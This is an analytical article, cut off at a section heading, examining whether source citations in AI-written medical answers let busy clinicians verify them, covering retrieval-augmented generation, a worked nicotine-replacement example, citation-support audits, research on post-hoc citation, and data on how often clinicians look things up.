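# Whether source citations let busy users verify AI answers

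## Cited AI answers and what it means to verify one

A cited answer is an AI-written answer to a user's question, with numbers after its sentences that refer to a list of documents at the end. General chatbots produce cited answers within seconds, and so do tools for particular professions, including tools for doctors, nurses and other clinicians.

Language models, the programs that write the answers, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and readers cannot tell from the wording which ones are false. A citation lets the reader open the source and check the statement against it. Vendors and regulators both treat citations as the user's means of checking an answer. Whether this works depends at least as much on what users do with the citations as on the software.

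Medicine is a good field for studying whether citations let busy users verify AI answers, because researchers have measured for decades how clinicians look things up, and large numbers of clinicians now use cited answers. In *OpenEvidence*, an assessment for teaching hospitals in Louisiana, Paragi (2026) cites the company's own figure of more than 20 million consultations a month for a single tool.

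### How a program produces a cited answer

Most cited answers come from retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the system first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers documents, cuts each one into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and stores with every passage a long list of numbers called an embedding. A separate model computes the embeddings so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding too and picks out the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Many systems also search for matching words and then re-rank the candidates. A chatbot that works from the open web uses a search engine for this stage instead.

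The system then gives the language model the question and the best few passages, each with a label, and instructs it to answer from the passages and mark which passage each statement is based on. The model generates the answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far, and it generates the markers the same way. Ordinary software then turns each marker into a numbered link.

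Some systems work in the other order, with the model writing first and the system then looking for a passage that matches each sentence. Others add a filter that removes unsourced text. OpenEvidence's makers say theirs rejects any response that the system cannot link to a verified source. Paragi, who relays this description, warns that a citation may still be inaccurate or irrelevant to the patient.

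Errors can enter at any step of this process. The search may miss the best document. Cutting a paper into passages can separate a finding from its conditions, since findings are usually in the abstract and exclusion criteria in the methods. The model may mix the passages with what it learned in training, or attach a citation to the wrong sentence. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that retrieval can even lower a model's performance if it brings in the wrong material or the model makes poor use of what was retrieved.

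### The products, and where clinicians meet them

OpenEvidence is free to verified health professionals in the United States. The company says it searches some 35 million publications and has licences for the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA journals and for the treatment pathways of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. A slower mode, DeepConsult, compares hundreds of studies for one question. Paragi writes that when the published literature has no answer, the system can draw on more than ten million observational studies that another company, Atropos Health, generated from patient records and insurance claims. A citation to one of these studies leads to a computed analysis that has not been peer reviewed or published in a journal.

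Wolters Kluwer makes UpToDate Expert AI and publishes UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals buy for their staff. UpToDate is a pre-appraised source, meaning a guideline or reference work whose editors have already judged the underlying studies. A clinician who follows a link to an UpToDate entry therefore finds a specialist's reading of the research and has to go one step further to reach the studies.

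General chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, cite whatever the search turns up. That may be a trial report, a hospital's patient leaflet or a news story, sometimes all in one answer.

The clinical tools have better libraries than the general models, but that doesn't guarantee better answers. Vishwanath and colleagues gave 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination to both clinical tools and to three general models from late 2025, all since superseded. GPT-5 got 96.2% right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate Expert AI. The grading covered the answers but not the references, so the result doesn't show how well users could check the answers.

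Clinicians use these tools largely at the point of care, while dealing with a particular patient. They want to know what to do next, and the cited answer gives them finished advice, with the references as optional further reading.

### What "verify" covers

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a post by a physician who writes about AI in medicine, divides verifying an answer into three tasks. Source verification means checking that the references exist and contain the information. Interpretation verification means checking that the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations, exclusion criteria and conflicting findings. Summary verification means checking that the conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the particular patient.

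This is a sensible start, but each step bundles together tasks that can come apart. A paper can exist and not contain the claim. A model can report a study with all its caveats, and the study can still be a bad one. A finer division has six tasks:

- The source exists, and the reference leads to the document that the writer meant.
- The document contains the claim.
- The answer gives the claim with the limits that the document sets on it.
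- The source is itself sound.
- The claim applies to this patient.
- The answer has left out no important evidence on the other side.

These tasks require very different amounts of work and skill. Anyone with a working link can confirm that a paper exists and find a sentence in it. To see the limits on a claim, a reader has to read the methods, and often the footnotes. To decide whether a study is sound, a reader needs critical appraisal, which means judging how far the study's design, statistics and population justify its conclusion and its use for a given patient. Medical schools teach this as a separate skill.

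Users cannot complete the last two tasks on the list from the references, even if the citations are flawless. A journal article contains nothing about the man in bed 12, so only someone who knows him can say whether he resembles the people in the trial. Looking for omitted evidence requires a new search, because a reference list contains only what somebody chose to include.

An answer is verifiable if a reader with enough time and skill could check it using its sources, and verified once somebody has done so. A vendor can make answers verifiable, but a person (or perhaps another program) still has to verify them. A product's answers can therefore all be verifiable even if its users have never verified one. Verification also carries over only partly from one case to another. A colleague who checked the same answer last week for a different patient has settled whether the paper exists and what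 it contains, but not whether it applies to the current patient.

### One question, checked all the way through

One clinical question shows why each task is on the list. It comes from *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, in which van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) put 16 such questions to 109 medical students, doctors and nurses. A hospital patient had a heart attack two days ago and is threatening to sign himself out. The clinician suspects nicotine withdrawal. The patient wants to stop smoking and asks whether he can start nicotine replacement therapy, which means patches, gum and other products that deliver nicotine without smoke.

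The researchers answer yes and cite two papers as evidence, with the "PubMed IDs" 3417926 and 3459718. No AI was involved, but their answer has the same form as a cited AI answer, and they had every reason to get the references right.

The study's protocol in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions Under Time and System* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) has a table with 22 references, of which only the two for a question about cervical smears fit their question. The two listed for the nicotine question are real papers, but neither has anything to do with nicotine. One, from 1988, is about what makes mothers confident or uncertain, and the other, from 1986, is about heart damage from anthracyclines, a family of cancer drugs. For a question on glucosamine and arthritis, the protocol lists an essay on infectious disease and the unity of humankind.

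The most likely explanation is a mix-up between two numbering systems. The researchers drew their documents from PubMed Central, an archive of free full-text papers that numbers its articles separately from PubMed, and someone seems to have looked up PubMed Central numbers in PubMed. As a PubMed Central number, 3459718 belongs to *Effectiveness of two intensive treatment methods for smoking cessation and relapse prevention* (Berndt, Bolman and colleagues, 2012), which at least concerns smokers with heart disease. A reader who checked only that the references exist would have missed all of this.

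The paper contains the claim in a general form. Berndt and colleagues say nicotine replacement is proven safe for cardiac patients, and safer for them than smoking. They do not specifically discuss the second day after a heart attack, but their patients were in a similar situation. All had been on the cardiac ward for less than 96 hours, and about 85% had an acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks.

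The paper describes the plan of a trial and the 625 patients who joined, but it reports no results. Its statements about safety rest on older publications, including a systematic review from 1999 and a set of guidelines from 2001. The trial's rules were also much more cautious than the paper's claim that nicotine replacement is safer than smoking. Nurses did not enrol patients whose heart condition was unstable. A cardiologist had to approve the patches for each patient because of possible contraindications, and only people who had smoked more than ten cigarettes a day qualified. The safety claim appears in the background section and the exclusion of unstable patients appears in the methods, so a retrieval system that fetched only the background passage would give the model the claim without the exclusion.

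"Safer than smoking" answers the question if the man will otherwise light a cigarette, which he seems about to do. It is much less helpful for judging whether a patch is safer than no nicotine at all.

The source may well be sound for its own purpose, which was to compare telephone counselling with face-to-face counselling. But eligible patients in both counselling groups got patches, and the comparison group got no extra treatment, so even the finished trial could not have isolated the effect of nicotine. The appraisal has to move on to the older papers and then to the wider research, which a hurried reader can badly misread. *A systematic review of possible serious adverse health effects of nicotine replacement* discusses a British database of 33,247 people with prescriptions for nicotine replacement. Their rate of heart attacks was 5.55 times the usual in the 56 days before the prescription,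 because doctors were prescribing nicotine replacement to people who had just had heart attacks. A hurried reader could mistake that figure for harm caused by the treatment. In the 56 days after the prescription, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.97, a range that includes no increase.

Verifying the answer includes checking whether the claim applies to this patient. That depends on the patient's blood pressure, heart rhythm and number of cigarettes, none of which are in the question. Under the British label for NiQuitin patches, heart attack patients who are still in hospital and haemodynamically unstable (with unsteady circulation) should first try to stop smoking without drugs. If that fails, they may use patches, but only under medical supervision. This comes from an undated copy of the label on the site of NCSCT, a training centre for stop-smoking staff.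 The label for another nicotine product on emc, an online collection of British medicine labels, has much the same rule. A doctor with the patient's chart can quickly check whether it applies.

The answer left out a lot of guidance, both for and against using the patch. The same brand's label on the Swedish Medical Products Agency's site rules out the patch after a recent heart attack. *Behavioral activation for smoking cessation and mood management following a cardiac event*, a pilot trial, cites clinical guidelines that advise caution with the patch for two weeks. *Cardiovascular Effects of Smoking and Smoking Cessation*, a review, notes contraindications in the first 48 hours, the period this patient is in. *Smoking Cessation Strategies After Acute Coronary Syndrome*, another review, lists allergy as the only significant reason to avoid nicotine replacement.

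The most direct evidence came later. Pack, Priya and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Safety of Nicotine Replacement in Smokers Hospitalized With Coronary Heart Disease*, examined the records of 27,459 smokers in 270 hospitals. They matched the 4,885 who started nicotine replacement within two days of admission with similar patients who received none. Among the heart attack patients, 2.1% of those on nicotine replacement died in hospital, against 2.3% of the others. Pack and colleagues conclude that the treatment is safe and reasonable. Matching can only account for recorded differences, however, and doctors may have withheld patches from the sickest patients for reasons they didn't record. The British labels give a shortage of safety data as the reason for their caution, and this study partly fills that gap. Reviews of the trials also tend to support the treatment's safety. *A systematic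 review of RCTs to examine the risk of adverse cardiovascular events* describes an earlier analysis by Mills and colleagues, who found more cardiovascular complaints with nicotine replacement when they counted palpitations, but no significant association when they counted only major events.

The original collection was a snapshot from January 2014, so no search of it could have found the 2018 study. Every collection that a cited answer draws on also has a cutoff date.

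The answer "yes, if he is stable and his cardiologist agrees" looks about right. The researchers' plain "yes" was defensible, but its references were nearly useless. A conscientious clinician who looked up the two numbers and found a paper about mothers would have had good reason to distrust an answer that was more or less correct.

### Support and origin

The example also shows that the word "source" is ambiguous. A citation may point to a document that, read properly, shows the statement to be true, or to the place where the writer got the statement. Here the two were different, though people tend to assume they are the same. The nicotine question, apparently together with its answer, came from a 2005 study, and an answer from 2005 cannot have originated in a 2012 paper. The physician on van der Vegt's team went through the collection afterwards to make sure it held at least one relevant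 paper for every question.

AI answers can also cite a source that supports a claim but isn't where the claim came from, or the reverse. If a model writes from memory and references are added later, a cited paper may support a sentence it played no part in producing. A model that writes from a retrieved passage may correctly cite it as the origin but misinterpret it. Support matters most to a clinician making a decision, but origin matters too, because searching for passages that match a finished sentence tends to find papers that agree with it and miss those that don't. This makes omitted evidence harder to notice.

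### The argument for citations

With the tasks laid out, it is possible to write down the reasoning behind the claim that citations let users check AI answers:

1. The sources support the answer.
2. The reader has time to check them.
3. The reader opens them.
4. The reader can judge what they contain.
5. Checking leads the reader to reject wrong answers.

Therefore, citations protect the reader from wrong answers.

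The premise about support can only apply to correct answers. When an answer is wrong, its sources should not support it, and a competent reader should be able to see that. So the support premise is there to keep readers from rejecting correct answers, while the other four are there to help them catch errors.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the reader's own check fails. Suppose the man in the example is unstable, and an AI system has answered with an unqualified "yes" and a correct link to Berndt and colleagues. A clinician who has no time to click, or has time but doesn't, acts on the answer or ignores it without seeing the source. Participants in van der Vegt's experiment had three, six or nine minutes to search for each question, and did markedly worse when they felt short of time. A clinician who clicks but cannot judge the paper finds the sentence about safety, takes it for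 confirmation, and becomes surer of a wrong answer. Another reads on and sees that the paper excluded unstable patients, but assumes the system allowed for this and still accepts the answer. And if the link had led to the paper about mothers, a clinician whose patient was stable would have been unable to confirm the answer from it and would have had to start again.

To catch a wrong answer by checking, a reader must have time, open the source, judge it correctly, and then reject the answer. The chance of catching it is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented figures, if each chance is 90%, the reader catches about 66% of wrong answers. If the chance of opening the source falls to 10% and the others stay at 90%, the reader catches about 7%. The catch rate can't exceed the smallest of the four chances, so if only one reader in ten opens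 the sources, improving the sources can't raise the rate above one in ten.

This matters because vendors have the most control over the support premise. They can license better journals and filter out unsourced sentences, but they have little control over whether the reader has four free minutes or can spot a badly chosen comparison group.

This argument is about checks that individual readers make themselves. An argument about checks by others, such as an editor or a second program, would rest on different premises.

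### The rival account

A rival explanation is that citations work mainly as credibility cues, which are surface features that raise trust in a text without the reader checking its content. On this account, the reader sees the numbers and the names of famous journals, thinks that anyone could look them up, and trusts the answer more without doing so.

Well-referenced texts written by people have usually deserved some extra trust, because adding references takes effort and a false one can embarrass the author. A program adds references with almost no effort and has no reputation among colleagues to lose, so a habit of giving referenced texts extra trust may no longer be reasonable.

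Experiments on trust can distinguish between the two accounts. If readers check the citation, their trust should rise when the cited paper supports the statement and fall when the paper is about something else. If the citation works as a cue, trust should rise with either paper, because the two citations look alike after the word "yes".

Both accounts can be true at once, of different readers or of the same reader on different days, and the balance between them determines whether citations help. Suppose that a share *a* of readers would accept a certain wrong answer if it had no references. With references, a share *c* of readers catch the error by checking, while acceptance among the rest rises by *d*. The share who accept the wrong answer is then (1 − *c*)(*a* + *d*), which is smaller than *a* only if *d* is smaller than *ac*/(1 − *c*). If *a* is 60% and *c* is the 7% from the earlier calculation,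 references increase the number of people who accept the wrong answer once they raise acceptance among non-checking readers by more than a limit of just under five percentage points.

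## Whether the cited sources support the answers

Researchers can test whether cited sources support AI answers by comparing the two, without observing readers. Many score the results using citation recall and citation precision, two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*.

### Two measures of support

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that the attached sources fully support:

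citation recall = *S* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of statements the answer makes about the world, and *S* is the number of those that their attached sources, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they belong to:

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations, and *F* is the number that support their whole statement on their own. *P* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the sources cited for that statement support all of it together but no single source does. Without *P*, an answer would lose marks for combining sources.

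Suppose a chatbot gave this invented answer about nicotine patches:

| Statement | Attached sources | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| Patches help hospital patients stop smoking. | A | A trial in hospital patients with this result |
| They ease cravings and irritability. | B and C | B covers only cravings, C only irritability |
| Treatment can begin on the day of a heart attack. | D | A study of outpatients with stable heart disease |
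| Patients should take the patch off if the skin blisters. | None | Nothing to check |

The sources fully support two of the four statements, so citation recall is 50%. Source A supports its statement alone, B and C jointly support another, and D doesn't support its statement. Three of the four citations therefore provide support, so citation precision is 75%.

When recall is low, readers have no source to check many of the statements against, and when precision is low, many of the cited documents don't help them. A system can improve one measure at the expense of the other. Attaching fifty papers to every sentence would raise recall but sharply lower precision, while citing sources only for the safest sentence could give perfect precision but low recall. Neither measure covers whether the source is right or whether the answer left out opposing evidence.

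### Audits of the first cited answers

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and paid 34 people to grade the answers. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, close to the figures for the invented answer above. Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

The graders also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and products with more precise citations tended to score lower. Bing Chat had the best citation precision and the lowest helpfulness score, while YouChat had the worst precision and the highest score. The correlation was −0.96, though it is based on only four products. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from web pages explains it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed pages about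 biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was irrelevant.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the medical counterpart, an automated audit called SourceCheckup. The researchers took 400 pages from each of three sources, the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate and a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, and had GPT-4 write one question from each page. In January 2024 five models answered the questions and listed their sources.

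GPT-4 then split each answer into statements that someone could check separately. One sentence gave the rate of iron-overload disease among people with a certain mutation as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. GPT-4 split this into two statements, since a source might support only one of the figures. Software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source in the answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it. This is more generous than citation recall, which requires the supporting source to be attached to the statement. A reader who checked only the nearest citation could have found less support than the audit did.

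GPT-4 was grading answers that included its own, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three doctors. On 284 pairs of statement and source, GPT-4's verdicts matched the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and confirmed that 105 were.

GPT-4 with web search did best. Its sources supported 69.4% of its statements, and they supported every statement in 54.3% of its answers. Without search, those figures were 42.2% and 22.7% for GPT-4 and 14.3% and 7.6% for Gemini Pro. The type of question mattered as much as the model. With search, GPT-4's sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of its answers to those from Reddit, where people ask messier questions that no single page answers.

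*Nature Communications* published a later version in 2025. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported, and even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported.

### What the 2026 audits found

Invented references, once the most notorious fault of language models, are now rare in the clinical tools. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts, about 33 per answer. They confirmed no reference as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references support the clinical claims, so their result shows only that the sources exist, which is the easiest part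 of verification.

Other evaluations suggest that answers can be wrong even when their citations are real. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, also reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but that its limitations include errors of interpretation despite accurate citations. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) describe asking OpenEvidence 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines in March 2025. They saw no meaningful invention of sources, yet neurologists rated only 82.5% of the answers correct. The rest, all of which came with real references, were wrong, incomplete or misleading in some detail.

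None of these studies reports how often a clinical tool's citations support its answers, and the best recent evidence comes from general models. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three Chinese models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) access to PubMed and other databases and asked them unsolved biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a real source. GLM-5.1, one of the tested models, then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged that 15.9% did not support the claim. A judge from another company found that 10.6% did not. Many more sources gave only partial support.

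In one case, a model wrote that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 but gave the PubMed ID of an eye study. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. A person made the same kind of mistake with a citation that sent readers with a question about nicotine to a paper about mothers.

Jeong calls the 15.9% provisional because no medical experts have checked it. A few non-experts who looked at a sample flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did. But judging 149 citations from the full text instead of the abstract gave 16.1%, so using abstracts probably didn't distort the result much. Figures from outside medicine are similar. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test of systems that write long research reports, in which citation accuracy ranged from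 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

The most demanding test used newer models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, published in September, had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each claim had to come with an exact quotation from the guideline, and the quotation alone had to support the whole claim. The results for six of the models were:

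| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims that the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

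The larger models copied quotations accurately, but the quotations often didn't support everything in their answers. In most of these cases, the answer added a detail that the quotation didn't cover. For example, claude-opus-5 advised low-dose aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the timing. As the last column shows, the missing support was usually somewhere in the guideline sections that the model had been given. A reader could have found it there, but only by doing the search that the quotation was meant to save them.

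Outright contradiction was very rare, at 2 of the 7,049 claims that had an exact quotation. More worrying are the 408 claims (about 6%) across all fourteen models that went further than the guideline, either by strengthening a recommendation or by extending it to more patients. A busy reader is likely to miss these because the quotation is on the right subject and close in meaning to the claim.

These conditions favored the models. The questions came from the guidelines, so each one had an answer to find, and the models did not have to choose among conflicting papers. The grader was one of the fourteen models, although it agreed well with two human annotators, both of whom co-wrote the paper. Zhang and colleagues also found that support improved for most models when the instructions explicitly required a quotation for every part of a claim, so some of the gap is due to how they worded the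 instructions. The leading models in December 2026 are newer than any in these audits.

### Why invented references became rare and misread ones did not

A model without search generates references the same way it generates any other text, so it produces a plausible author, journal and number whether or not the paper exists. In SourceCheckup, between 31% and 59% of the web addresses from models without search did not lead to a page, and an internet archive had almost no record of those pages.

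With retrieval, the model only has to produce the label of a document the system already holds. Software can also look up an identifier and delete it if the database has no such entry. Adding search to GPT-4 cut the share of dead links from 31% to under 1%.

Models can start fabricating citations again when they stop relying on retrieval. In Jeong's test, GLM-5.1 had access to the same databases as the other models, but about 15% of the identifiers it gave did not exist. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers, which it had produced "based on training knowledge". *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes preliminary tests in which leading models also gave plausible DOIs (the standard identifiers of journal articles) that led nowhere or to unrelated papers.

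A person or another program has to read the cited passage and compare it with the sentence to determine whether the paper supports it. A database lookup cannot do this, so several kinds of error can occur even when every link works.

The most obvious error is misreading the cited source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes one that gave February 2024 as the end of a British investigation into Amazon. The government page it cited gives 3 November. Between 10% and 20% of the claims in such reports could not be verified from their citations.

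Selective citation is harder to spot. If seven trials have tested a treatment and the search returns only the two that favoured it, an answer can describe both accurately, with 100% citation recall and precision, and still be misleading. Tools that search only good journals have this problem too, since those journals also publish trials with conflicting results.

An answer can also combine accurate statements into a conclusion that no source contains. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, another shows that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, and the answer cites both to conclude that the drug prevents strokes. Neither paper tested whether the drug prevents strokes, and some drugs improve a measurement without helping the patient. A lenient grader might still accept the two papers as joint support.

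### Citations added after the fact

Sometimes the cited source played no part in the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model may instead answer from its training and then cite whichever passage seems to match, which they call post-rationalization.

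The researchers tested whether Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to write cited answers, cites passages for their meaning. The model answered general-knowledge questions from five passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The added phrase isn't evidence, so a model that cites according to meaning should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

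The two high figures may include passages that a model would have cited anyway. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and added runs without the planted words. Among passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, counting any citation of them, it cited 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

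The planted words did change some citations when they were added to relevant passages that the model had not cited. The model switched to the doctored passage for about one cited sentence in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third, and only 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

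Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. The rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited, so they did not encourage more faithful citation. A weakness of Khan and Bhuyan's method, which they acknowledge, is that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

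*Cited but Unused* (2026) avoids this difficulty by separating values that a model took from the passages and values that it supplied from memory. Four open models from 2024 attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, even though the cited passages could not support those claims. The rate was about the same for claims taken from the passages. Claims from memory made up only about 8% to 20% of the total. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It examined the internals of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that whether the model cited a passage depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. These results all come from models that are small or old by 2026 standards, and the rates in commercial clinical tools could be quite different.

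For a reader who opens the source, faithfulness matters less than it may seem, because a supporting passage supports the statement regardless of how the model arrived at the statement. Citations added late can even be better. The system in *MedCite* (2025) raised citation quality by running a second search for sources after the model had written its answer.

The research matters more for readers who don't open the source, because it gives them reason to doubt that an answer came from the guideline it cites. If a guideline has just changed a dose, for example, a model could give the old dose from its training and cite the new guideline. Readers would see the discrepancy if they opened the document, but the title alone would reassure them.

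### How errors add up over an answer

An answer usually contains several statements, so cited sources can support most statements but fully support few answers. If an answer contains ten statements, and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is about 35% (0.9^10). For a 90% chance that all ten are supported, each statement would need a chance of about 99%.

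Independence between errors is a strong assumption, though. With the same 90% per statement, the errors could all fall in one answer out of ten, leaving 90% of answers without errors, or every answer could contain exactly one.

In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 with search averaged 6.18 statements per answer, and its sources supported 69.4% of them. If each statement's chance of support were independent of the others, only about 10% of answers would be fully supported. The actual figure was 54.3%, so unsupported statements were heavily concentrated in certain answers. This is partly because the model gave no sources for over 20% of the questions, which left every statement in those answers unsupported. If we exclude those answers and assume they were of average length, about 87% of the remaining statements were supported. Independence would then predict full support for about 42% of the remaining answers,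 but the actual figure was about 68%.

Errors are likely to cluster somewhat within answers. If the search misses the key document, every statement that depended on it loses its support. Hard questions produce more errors than easy ones, and a model that misunderstands a trial early in an answer will probably base later statements on the mistake. A user who finds one bad citation therefore has more reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

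### When missing support does no harm

Many unsupported statements are true. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. A clinician doesn't need a source to know that insulin lowers blood sugar. If only two of an answer's ten statements affect the decision, and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, there is an 81% chance that both are.

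This is somewhat reassuring if errors are as likely in important statements as in unimportant ones. But the additions that Zhang and colleagues found included details such as when to start a drug, which a clinician may well act on.

The audits also rarely record whether the unsupported statements were true, although the support premise concerns only correct answers. A figure such as 30% unsupported includes both true and false statements, so a clinician can't use it to work out how many answers would have misled them.

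## How often clinicians look things up and how long they spend

The second premise of the argument for citations is that readers have time to check the sources. Well before AI, observers collected figures on this by following doctors at work, writing down the questions that came up and timing the search for answers.

### Questions that nobody looks up

The best-known count comes from a random sample of 103 family doctors in eastern Iowa, described in *Analysis of questions asked by family physicians regarding patient care* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2000, reprinted from 1999). Investigators spent two half-days with each doctor and collected 1,101 questions about patient care. Typical questions were about the cause of a symptom, the dose of a drug or how to manage a disease.

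The doctors did not immediately try to answer 702 of the questions (64%). They pursued the other 399, spending less than two minutes on each on average, and found answers to 318, mostly from books or colleagues close at hand. Only two of the 1,101 questions led to a formal literature search. The visits add up to about 103 working days, so the doctors did roughly one search per 50 days of practice.

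Ely and colleagues counted 702 questions that doctors did not immediately pursue, but Van der Vegt and colleagues cite that figure as the number left unanswered. Doctors pursued another 81 questions without success, so 783 (71%) went without an immediate answer. Some doctors may have looked things up in the evening, after the observer had left.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care*, interviewed 45 doctors and nurses straight after a clinical session in 2019. Of the 29 who had had a question, 21 said they had answered it during the session. The other eight intended to look later, and four of them had an answer when the interviewer rang a week afterwards. These clinicians did much better than the Iowa doctors, but the researchers counted people rather than questions and relied on the clinicians' own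 accounts. Most work computers in the clinics had no internet access, for security reasons, so the clinicians used their own phones or what one nurse called "the laziest method", asking a colleague.

The most useful summary of the older research is *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a systematic review by Del Fiol and colleagues. They screened 21,710 references and kept 72 studies. In 11 of the studies, researchers had briefly interviewed clinicians after each patient and collected 7,012 questions in all. The pooled results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

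- Clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient (0.38 to 0.77).
- They pursued 51% of their questions (36% to 66%).
- They found answers to 78% of the questions they pursued (67% to 88%).

The main barriers to looking things up were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed. That doubt is partly mistaken. *Clinical questions in primary care* found that pre-appraised sources could answer most of the questions clinicians raised at two practices, although both practices train students and are unlikely to be representative. The lack of time is harder to dismiss. Del Fiol and colleagues also remark that the overall picture stayed fairly stable even as online references became widely available. Their search ended in May 2011, so the review does not cover AI.

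### A day with twenty patients

At these average rates, a clinician who sees 20 patients in a day would have about 11 questions, pursue about 6 and answer 4 or 5, leaving about 7 unanswered. The outer columns of the table repeat the calculation with the lower and upper ends of all three confidence intervals.

| In a day with 20 patients | All three at the lower end | Pooled means | All three at the upper end |
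|---|---|---|---|
| Questions raised | 7.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Questions pursued | 2.7 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Questions answered | 1.8 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The true averages are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their three intervals, so the outer columns exaggerate the uncertainty about the average clinician. They also understate how much clinicians differ, because a confidence interval for a mean doesn't describe the spread of individuals. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a review by Coumou and Meijman in which studies of primary care ranged from 0.07 to 1.85 questions per consultation, or about 1 to 37 questions in a day with 20 patients. The review also found that the share of questions leading to any search varied widely, according to *A Cost-Consequences Analysis of a Primary Care Librarian Question and Answering Service*.

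Multiplying the means assumes that the share of questions pursued doesn't depend on how many arise. Suppose clinicians at one clinic raise 1.0 question per patient and pursue 30% of them, while those at another raise 0.2 and pursue 70%. The averages are 0.6 questions and 50%, which multiply to 6 pursued questions per 20 patients, but the actual average of the two clinics is 4.4. If clinicians with many questions pursue a smaller share of them, as seems likely, the figure of 6 is too high.

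The calculation also assumes that doctors look up the same share of their questions on busy and quiet days. Lack of time is a main reason for not looking, so a doctor with 30 patients probably looks up a smaller share than a doctor with 12.

Over two half-days, each doctor in the Iowa study had 10.7 questions on average, pursued 3.9 of them and answered 3.1. The number of questions is close to that in the middle column, but the Iowa doctors pursued fewer. A reasonable estimate is that a primary care clinician looks something up three to six times a day.

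### How long a search takes

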